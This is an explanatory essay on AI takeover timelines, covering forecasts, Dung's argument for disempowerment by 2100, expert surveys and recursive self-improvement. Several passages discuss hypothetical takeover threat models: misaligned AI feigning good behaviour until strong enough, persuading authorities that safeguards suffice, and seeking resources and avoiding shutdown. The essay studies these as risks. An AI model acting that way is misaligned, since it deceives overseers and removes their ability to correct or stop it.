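# Will AI takeover come this century or later, and what does the date mean for alignment work?

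## What does "AI takeover this century" mean?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event where artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, either suddenly or gradually. The novelist Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, and that this was only a matter of time. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, made a similar prediction in 1951. Neither gave a date. Much of the debate is now about the date, and people on different sides often have different events in mind. Some researchers think AI could take control within years. Others accept that it could happen but place it long after 2100, and some of them conclude that the problem can wait.

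### Takeover, alignment and ability

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes takeover as AI systems actively seizing power and thereby disempowering humanity. He distinguishes three losses that people might suffer. Domination means AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them act as they otherwise would not. Incapacitation means people can no longer get what they need for a decent life, such as food, shelter and the company of others. Disenfranchisement means humanity as a whole no longer has a say in the decisions that shape civilisation. Most writers on takeover mainly have disenfranchisement in mind. Bales treats extinction separately from all three, since humanity could lose its influence and still survive.

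The term excludes some other disasters, such as a dictator using obedient AI to seize a country for himself. It also excludes an AI system escaping its operators' control without ruling anyone. According to a summary by the security association ASIS International, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such "loss of control" as a hypothesised malfunction that could be costly or impossible to reverse.

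A takeover could also happen without a coup. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the argument that people could lose influence because machines outcompete them as workers, decision-makers, artists and companions, without any AI plotting. He adds that "gradual" may still mean a few years, so a gradual takeover would not necessarily come late.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, but researchers who ask forecasters about it need a more precise definition. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, counts extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which world output stays under $1 trillion a year or the population stays under one million. Under this definition, permanent AI rule over a large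 and comfortable human population would be a takeover but not an existential catastrophe, so the two can have different probabilities.

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and an AI system with other goals is misaligned. Suppose a company trains a system to write papers with new scientific insights, but the system learns instead to write papers that reviewers find convincing. It may be excellent at science and still have the wrong goal, and reviewers will find the problem harder to notice as the system improves.

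Two more terms describe what AI can do, whatever its goals. Rosenberg and colleagues define powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains. Superintelligence is more capable still, and in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress, it means AI "much better than the best humans" at virtually all cognitive tasks.

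### The dates people confuse

Forecasts of when AI will reach some stated milestone go by the name of timelines. In November 2026, with several well-known forecasters moving their dates closer, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, listed six things that "time until" can refer to:

| Time until… | What has happened by then |
|---|---|
| a capability | Some AI system can do a particular thing |
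| a physical effect | AI has had some stated impact on the physical world |
| the point of no return | Human decisions can no longer, in practice, change the outcome |
| the automation of AI research | AI does the research, with humans effectively out of the loop |
| visible takeover | AI systems are clearly in charge |
| extinction | Every human is dead |

Machines could replace human AI researchers well before the point of no return, and a takeover may never lead to extinction.

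*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two milestones that show how much the rows can differ. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists, roughly, when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. This milestone falls under the automation of AI research. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, falls under capability. Automating research could quickly lead to this broader capability through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. But neither milestone is a takeover, since an AI that outperforms every expert might still do as people ask.

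The point of no return is the hardest date to observe. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* defines it as the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, though he expects a drawn-out period rather than a single day. It might fall when a company deploys a misaligned system, when training finishes, or years earlier. He reasons that a misaligned AI only needs to neutralise its opposition to win, not run the world. It might do so by persuading the authorities that existing safeguards work and that the people asking for more are paranoid. That could take far less time than transforming the economy, which requires new factories, new products and the displacement of old firms.

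Kokotajlo draws a precedent from colonial history. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and non-Europeans could do little to reverse it. World economic growth picked up strongly only around 1850, so anyone relying on output figures to detect the change would have been some 150 years late. He warns against leaning heavily on such analogies, and others surely point elsewhere. Still, the example shows that slow economic growth does not prove the outcome is undecided.

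Two dates matter most for the argument about early and late takeover. The capability date is when AI becomes able to take over. The takeover date is when it does so, which may be long afterwards or never. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a capability date in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), where he asks when AI could take over from humanity "were it misaligned". He also concedes that such thresholds are blurred. People can still be right to plan for a threshold in advance, even if they can't identify the exact moment it is crossed.

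### An argument for takeover by 2100

Leonard Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, gives the claim its most explicit form. By permanent disempowerment he means that humanity can never again determine its own future, in the way that chimpanzees now depend on human plans they cannot influence. Extinction is one case of it. His argument has five premises, which in slightly simplified form are these:

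1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is able to disempower humanity for good.
2. If they are able to build it by then, somebody will.
3. If somebody builds such AI by 2100, some of it will be misaligned.
4. If some of it is misaligned, some of the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity.
5. If such AI tries, humanity will have lost control by 2100.

"Able" is meant in the strong sense that someone would succeed if they tried. For example, the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is able to beat Dung at chess, although he might choose to lose.

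Premise 1 is mostly about the date. Dung argues that humans came to dominate other mammals through superior cognitive abilities, and that AI also works faster, does not tire, and can run in hundreds of thousands of copies. He therefore thinks that AI well short of superintelligence could be enough. Models have kept gaining abilities as developers trained them with more data and computing power, and Dung cites a projection by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that the computing power available for the largest training runs will grow about ten billion-fold between 2025 and 2100. Even if that is not enough, more years remain before 2100 than have passed since the field began in 1956. He grants that a nuclear war could halt progress. The case for this premise has strengthened since Dung wrote, when GPT-4 was among the strongest models. Lifland and colleagues now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in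 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

Premise 2 bears on both whether takeover happens and when, because a permanent ban on dangerous AI would prevent takeover, while a ban that collapsed after eighty years would only postpone it. In support of the premise, Dung points to commercial and military incentives. He adds that algorithms leak and computing gets cheaper, so many governments and small groups can later do what one company can do today. He distinguishes AI from nuclear weapons, which states have restrained, on the grounds that few actors can build a bomb, bombs add nothing to economic growth, and everybody agrees they are dangerous.

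Premises 3 and 4 concern whether takeover happens. Developers have to specify the right goals and make sure that a system keeps to them in situations its training never covered. A capable system with bad goals would have reason to behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending, so people may not get a second attempt. When many developers are building such systems, a failure by one of them is enough for takeover. Dung considers the possibility that lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones, and that aligned AI then keeps the rest in check, but he thinks this requires several favourable assumptions to all hold.

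Premise 4 rests on what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent will usually get more of whatever it ultimately wants by staying in operation, gathering resources and removing anyone who could interfere. This would apply even to a misaligned AI that wanted something harmless. Critics reply that humans also gain from power, yet hardly any try to subjugate everyone else. Dung answers that most people lack the means and care about others, and that a mind with messy motives is not necessarily friendly. The premise relies on theory about agents nobody has yet observed, and even sympathetic readers disagree about it. Bales, who takes the danger seriously enough to analyse it, guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts such arguments and partly because he expects people to reduce the risk.

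Premise 5 is close to true by definition, given what "able" means. Its only substantive claim is about timing, since an AI might attempt a takeover before 2100 and succeed afterwards. Dung finds this implausible, and adds that a takeover soon after 2100 would make his argument wrong as stated but no less significant.

He invites readers to give each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. Multiplying these gives a minimum probability for the conclusion, since there are other routes to it, such as people unleashing dangerous AI on purpose. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives 80% to each of the first four premises and 95% to the fifth. The product is about 39%. If she then decides that the technology will probably come late and cuts premise 1 to 20%, the product drops to about 10%, even though she hasn't changed her mind about anything that might happen in 2150.

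### Two ways of expecting it later

The reply that takeover lies far in the future comes in two forms, and they fail or succeed for different reasons.

On the late-capability view, AI able to take over will not exist for a very long time. This could be because current methods lack some ingredient of intelligence, or because war or regulation will slow AI development. Someone with this view rejects premise 1 or the dated version of premise 2, but can still accept everything Dung believes about misaligned goals.

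On the late-takeover view, such AI arrives soon, possibly within years, but gains control only much later. The early systems might be well aligned, while systems built much later are not. People might contain dangerous systems for generations before containment fails, or hand over decisions so slowly that no generation notices much of a change. Someone who holds this view accepts premises 1 and 2 but doubts the words "by 2100" in the premises that follow.

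The sceptics whom Rosenberg and colleagues recruited seem to fit the late-takeover view, though imperfectly. They thought powerful AI very likely by 2100, yet their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450. The question set a high bar for displacement, requiring AI to have at least as much power over people as people had over other animals in 2023. Some of these sceptics argued that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe damage. In that case, powerful AI might not yet be able to take over, and their view is partly a late-capability view. Displacement also differs from takeover in that it doesn't have to go against human wishes, since people might welcome it.

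Both views differ from the belief that takeover will never happen. Bales cites the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who has called the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", and Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that general AI is impossible. If either position is right, there is no takeover date to debate. Someone else might say "never" because she expects researchers to solve alignment in time. Her forecast depends on people doing that work, so it isn't a reason to stop.

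### Why 2100, and what a forecast is

Dung chose 2100 because people born now may live to see it, not because the year has any special significance for AI. He says he could have chosen a later year, which would make his conclusion easier to defend, or an earlier one, which would make it more alarming.

The choice greatly affects how far apart people seem. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%. For a wider list of severe harms over the next thousand years, the figures were 40% and 30%. The wider list explains some of that convergence, but the sceptics also spread their probability fairly evenly over the millennium, while the concerned group put most of theirs in this century.

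An annual hazard is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The research group Epoch AI explains a forecasting method with the same conditional form, which estimates the chance of human-level AI by some year given that none exists yet. If the hazard is a constant *h*, the chance of the event within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. A hazard of 0.1% a year comes to about 7% by the end of 2100 and about 63% over a thousand years. So a person can consistently think takeover is unlikely this century but likely eventually. A real hazard would not stay constant. It is close to zero until AI is able to take over. It could then jump, or fall again if people learn to control the AI they have built.

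A forecast is a spread of probability over many dates, with some left over for "never". Most published spreads for advanced AI peak early and trail off slowly over later dates, so the single most likely year comes well before the median, the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later had to add a note to *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were later. Ord's median for AI able to take over is 2038. His 80% interval, which leaves out a tenth of the probability at either end, runs from three years to a hundred. Although many would count him among those who expect early dates, he therefore gives about a one in ten chance that such AI comes after 2126 or never.

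## When do forecasters expect it, and how reliable have they been?

Forecasters who have debated the same arguments for weeks still differ by a factor of more than 150 on the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. But forecasts cover several different events, and how much forecasters appear to agree depends largely on which event they are asked about.

### Two attempts to settle the disagreement

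From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which paid domain experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts) for persuading one another. The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The two groups disagreed most about AI. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* reports that the experts gave a 3% chance of extinction caused by AI and the superforecasters 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost nobody changed their forecasts over the four months of discussion.

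The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a danger to humanity. Half the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and eleven concerned participants, all domain experts. The concerned group came through referrals from the effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. For eight weeks the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

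By the end of the debate, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The debate explained little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously in the months after GPT-4's release.

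Estimates varied widely around each group's median. Final estimates ran from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned participants, and from one in a million, which two people gave, to 2% among the sceptics, so the two ranges almost met. Many sceptics found their own figures alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that would bring the two sides closer, and collected forecasts on more than thirty questions, nearly all of which will resolve by 2030. The most useful one asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory.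 The middle pair of forecasters on this question were a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 22.7-point gap between them to about 21.5 points, a reduction of roughly 5%.

Much of this shrinkage comes from the case where testers find no such abilities and the concerned side lowers its estimates a little. The median sceptic's estimate would have risen from 0.1% to 1% if testers did find them, but the median sceptic thought there was only a 1% chance of that. Other questions mattered to only one side. If prominent alignment researchers halved their own risk estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would stay the same.

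The two groups gave similar probabilities of powerful AI by 2100 (90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned participants), but they disagreed about how quickly it would change the world. The median probability that world economic growth would exceed 15% in at least one year before 2070 was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, partly because they expected people to adopt new technology slowly.

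The sceptics' median date of 2450 deserves less attention than it tends to get, because it is one person's answer. Only eleven sceptics answered, so the median is the sixth answer in order, and three of the five after it were "never". The typical sceptic was thinking in centuries, but eleven answers are too few to distinguish 2450 from 2300 or 2700.

### Spreading 30% over a thousand years

The two groups' medians were much closer, at 30% and 40%, for a wider list of harms over the next thousand years. The list covered extinction through human misuse of AI, an AI's intentions or an accident. It also covered AI halving the human population or causing average well-being to fall below 4 on a ten-point scale.

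The sceptics' 30% covers 1,000 years, so it does not by itself give a figure for this century. If the risk were the same every year, the annual risk *h* would satisfy 1 − (1 − *h*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.30, which makes *h* about 0.036%. Over the 77 years from the study in 2023 to 2100, the total risk would then be 1 − (1 − 0.00036)⁷⁷, or about 2.7%. That is more than twenty times the sceptics' 0.12% for existential catastrophe over the same years, so a reader who assumes constant risk might conclude that they contradicted themselves.

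The 30% and 0.12% figures are for different events. A century in which AI made most people miserable would count towards the 30% but not the 0.12%, which requires extinction or a collapse lasting a million years. The median sceptic gave a 4% chance to a large drop in well-being by 2100 through human misuse of AI, double the concerned group's figure. For an AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the sceptics' median was 0.02% and the concerned group's was 12%. So a good part of what the sceptics feared this century was people doing harm with AI.

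Nor did the sceptics think the risk was constant. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about three periods separately, and the answers allow a rough annual hazard for each. The hazards below are calculated from the medians, with each period treated on its own:

| Period | Sceptics' median | Sceptics' annual hazard | Concerned median | Concerned annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 0.10% | 35% | 0.56% |
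| 2100–2200 | 12% | 0.13% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 2200–3023 | 20% | 0.03% | 1% | 0.001% |

The like-for-like comparison for this century is therefore 7.6% for the sceptics against 35% for the concerned group, a gap of less than five to one. The sceptics' figure is almost three times what an even spread would give. The order reverses after 2100, and the sceptics' estimate for the twenty-second century is four times the concerned group's. Concerned participants seem to expect that humanity will either meet disaster in the next few decades or have largely escaped the risk. The sceptics' estimated risk peaks in the twenty-second century and fades after 2200, which is much more specific than "some time in the distant future".

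These samples are small, and calculations based on their medians are only rough. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to 39.6%, but their median for the whole millennium was 30%. The totals can differ because the middle answer to each question may come from a different person.

None of these numbers is a probability of takeover, because people could survive a takeover in comfort. One concerned participant, though no less worried about takeover, cut their estimate of existential catastrophe from 65% to 55% because the discussions had made them think AI was more likely to take over without killing everybody.

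### Forecasts from 2026

The collaboration took place when GPT-4 was new. The institute's standing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), collects more recent views from experts, including AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters and members of the US public answer the same questions. The eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which almost every survey defines differently. Here it means a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

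According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Including the one-in-five chance that it doesn't moves the experts' overall median to the late 2050s. That chance matters a good deal for the late-capability view. It is double the 10% that the sceptics of 2023 gave to no powerful AI by 2100, though LEAP's definition is more demanding in some ways, since it sets a cost limit and covers every desk job.

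In its ninth round, between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel forecast the risk of catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts gave separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

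The institute has also begun to ask AI systems. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which it launched in September 2026, takes the median forecast of four leading models, at launch GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The forecasts run weekly. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) sets the first results beside the experts' answers to a similar question:

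| Chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO models, no scenario assumed | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts think that early arrival of very capable AI makes a catastrophe by 2100 about five times as likely, but still give a 90% chance that it won't happen. When no scenario is assumed, their median forecasts imply an annual risk of about 0.09% between 2030 and 2050 and 0.06% between 2050 and 2100. The models' forecasts imply 0.29% and 0.14%. In both sets of forecasts, the annual risk falls after 2050 but doesn't disappear.

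The models' forecasts are more pessimistic than the experts', but it is unclear how much weight they deserve. The institute argues for considering them because a model reached parity with superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But a benchmark can only score questions that have already resolved, so it can't show how accurate the models are about 2050. The four models' estimates also varied, from 1.5% by 2050 for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The models search the web for evidence, and their searches have probably turned up some of the human forecasts they are meant to supplement.

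People who work on the problem are more pessimistic than either. Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering of leaders in AI safety and related fields, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who allowed their answers to be published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Of these surveys' questions, this one is the closest to takeover, but it did not restrict the cause to AI. One respondent put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment was a significant possibility that might not be bad.

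The same respondents gave 2033 as their median date for AGI, which their survey defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. That is a harder target than LEAP's in some respects, but their date is about 25 years earlier than the experts' overall median. Selection must explain some of the gap, because a person who expects AGI in 2090 is less likely to make a career of AI safety and even less likely to be invited. Although the survey is good evidence of what the field's leaders believe, it only weakly supports their forecasts.

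### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Some of the shorter-range predictions can now be checked. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 169 participants in the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology.

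The superforecasters made larger errors on AI than the experts did. The tournament asked how well language models would score on three tests: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects; and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group gave to the actual results. The experts gave 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and the superforecasters gave 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. Three misses in the same direction look more like a mistaken view of how fast AI was moving than bad luck, although the tests are so closely related that they hardly count as independent trials.

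Later forecasters had more evidence and made the same mistake. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is about 4% a year. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that AI had solved one. More than a thousand AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 had been further off. Their median date for AI solving an open problem of that kind was around 2054.

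In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored a range of forecasters, including himself, against about eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. The best AI system scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

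Todd's explanation of his errors is useful because other people probably made them too. AI progress sped up in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. They tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4%, which looks trivial, is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

In LEAP's eighth survey round, the experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours, up from a starting point of 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. Forecasters have been adjusting their expectations. Over nine months, superforecasters' most common answer about AI's importance in 2040 moved from "technology of the decade",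 a category that includes credit cards, to "technology of the century", which includes electricity.

Some forecasts were too fast. Todd found the heads of AI companies a little too optimistic, and suggests that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within about three years, was also too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, thirteen months of developments in the scenario would take about twenty. By July 2026, a preliminary analysis had raised the figure to about 75%.

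The individual results were mixed. The scenario had AI scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, while its valuation fell short. The forecasters also lowered their estimate of how much AI had been speeding up AI research in early 2025, which the whole scenario depends on. Still, the scenario, which many readers dismissed as science fiction, missed by less than most of the careful surveys, which had underestimated progress rather than overestimated it.

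Some predictions of slow change have held up. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd notes that there has been none. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration claimed that the world changes slowly even when technology changes quickly, not that AI would stay bad at mathematics. The economic figures so far are consistent with their claim, but also with the view that the effects are about to appear.

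Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues have changed their dates several times, in both directions. Their *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gave 2027 as the most likely year. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made their timelines slightly shorter again. In November, an update by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues brought the dates forward sharply, largely because of evidence that AI was already accelerating research inside one company. The milestones differ a little from one update to the next, so the exact size of each move is hard to measure.

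Critics can fairly say that forecasts are not very stable if they move later and then earlier again within two years, but the movement is small for a question about 2100. Nobody's view of whether takeover comes this century should depend on whether coding is automated in 2027 or 2032. The width of the forecasts is more revealing. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165. Two of the best-known advocates of early dates thus each gave at least a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive well into the next century or later, or never.

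### What a few years of accuracy can show about 2100

Most research on forecasting skill concerns geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one large competition that established the superforecasters' reputation, questions were open for an average of 214 days. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered this research and co-authored the 2023 collaboration, has found with colleagues that experts can beat simple extrapolation on some questions even over 25 years, though they are far less accurate than over two. There is no evidence for periods longer than 25 years. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that, for long-range forecasts of technology, "there is no evidence that anyone can do this well."

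Waiting for the outcome won't help much either, because a catastrophe would settle the matter too late for anyone to use the answer, and years without one are only weak evidence for the sceptics. If the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 is 20%, as the concerned group estimated, and the hazard is constant, the risk is about 0.29% a year and the chance of getting through any ten years safely is 97%. With the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% by 2100, the chance of ten safe years is almost 100%. Ten safe years would therefore shift the odds between the two views by only about 3% in the sceptics' favour. Even reaching 2100 unharmed would shift them by only a quarter, because the concerned group also thought survival was the most likely result.

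Useful evidence about takeover has to come from steps along the way, and the record so far covers only some of them. It is evidence against the view that AI's abilities would grow slowly. Someone who believed in 2022 that powerful AI was a century off, and was then surprised by every test result for four years, has good reason to bring the date forward. This weakens the case that powerful AI will come late, but does much less to weaken the case that takeover will. Suppose a sceptic gives a 90% chance to powerful AI by 2100 and a 0.12% chance to catastrophe, and thinks any catastrophe would require powerful AI. If she raises the 90% to 99% but keeps the same estimate of how likely catastrophe is once powerful AI exists, her 0.12% becomes 0.13%.

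A sceptic who comes to expect powerful AI sooner should probably also raise her estimate of the risk of takeover by 2100. If powerful AI arrives in 2035 instead of 2085, there are fifty more years before 2100 in which people could lose control of it, and less time to prepare. The LEAP experts' fivefold difference between the slow and rapid scenarios is one estimate of how much this matters. Multiplying the sceptics' figure by five would give 0.6%, still far below 20%. The groups disagree mostly because they have different beliefs about how AI systems will behave and how societies will respond, and scores on mathematics tests are not evidence about either.

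Most of the questions from the 2023 collaboration will resolve in 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much a group that is right about 2030 should be trusted about 2100. The 2022 tournament is meant to help answer this. It included questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050, so researchers will be able to check whether the same people do well over each time span, though this will take decades. Until then, a good short-term record is a reason to take a forecaster's reasoning seriously, but it only weakly supports adopting their estimate for the end of the century.

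One sceptic in the collaboration found a way to check a forecast without waiting to see whether it came true. The sceptic had put the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred million, then asked on a call how likely it was that events over the next seven years would change that forecast. The answer was about 50%, and the change would almost certainly be upwards. Someone who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now, so the sceptic promptly multiplied it by ten. The same reasoning applies to dates. Forecasters who have brought their dates forward several times in a row, and expect to do so again, hold dates that are too late by their own reasoning. This applies less strongly to *AI 2027*, whose dates have moved in both directions.

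A thoughtful person could change an estimate tenfold in an afternoon, which suggests that very small probabilities are hard to estimate. When the institute asked members of the public for the odds of extinction, as one in some number, their estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower than when it asked for percentages. An institute researcher expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities, but the tournament did not test this. The difference between 0.12% and one in a million may come as much from how people handle small numbers as from what they believe about AI.

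*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability is the wrong way to express AI risk, because the uncertainty comes mainly from ignorance rather than chance. Suppose one side of a die has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, but it could be as high as four in six. CSET recommends reporting both the support an outcome already has and the most it could have given what nobody knows. For takeover by 2100, these two figures would be very far apart. A forecaster who reports only 0.12% or only 20% doesn't show that the evidence does little to rule out the other.

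## Why do some researchers expect the danger within years?

The case for an early takeover rests mostly on the idea that AI will soon do the research that improves AI. Until recently, human researchers did nearly all of that work, at a human pace. If AI systems take it on, past progress becomes a poor guide to future progress, and an ability that looks decades away on the old trend could be much closer. People used to argue about this largely from theory, but in autumn 2026 outside investigators tried to measure it inside an AI company, and several forecasters changed their predicted dates within days.

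### How AI research could speed itself up

Recursive self-improvement would work roughly like this. A company has its best AI system propose new training methods, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results. Some of the ideas work, so the next system gets more ability out of the same chips. The company can then run better AI researchers, or more copies of them, for the same money, so they find the next improvements sooner and the cycle starts again. A version of this loop that needs no extra chips is called a software-only singularity, and a loop that runs very fast is often called an intelligence explosion.

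Better AI makes research faster, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the balance between these effects, which is measured by a number called *r*. It is how many times software quality doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. "Quality" means how much research AI can do on a fixed set of chips.

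Suppose quality has just doubled. To double it again, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so this doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the last. But the AI researchers now work twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the one before.

With *r* = 2, that factor is about 0.71. If the first doubling takes six months (an illustrative figure), the second takes a little over four and the third takes three. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take 20 months. With *r* = 0.7, the factor is about 1.35. The second doubling takes eight months, the third takes eleven, and ten doublings take almost 27 years. The dividing line is *r* = 1, where every doubling takes six months and ten take five years.

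Taken literally, the formula for *r* = 2 allows infinitely many doublings within 21 months, so something must end the acceleration. Software can presumably get only so much ability out of a given chip, and *r* would fall as researchers approached that limit. Training a large model takes time, however clever its designers are. Some knowledge has to come from the outside world, which limits how fast researchers can get it. People could also end the acceleration by deciding to stop.

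Computing power for experiments may matter sooner than any of these, because AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose that labour and computing power contribute equally to research, and that a company's stock of chips stays fixed. Doubling the labour then multiplies research output by only √2, and the factor becomes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2). With *r* = 2 the factor is 1, so a loop that would have exploded keeps a steady pace instead. But better software could reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which would push the factor back down.

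Nobody has a reliable value of *r* for the leading companies. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, reviewed the question when he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). He calls the existing evidence very uncertain, but thinks it suggests that the loop might be strong enough to overcome both diminishing returns and the shortage of computing power.

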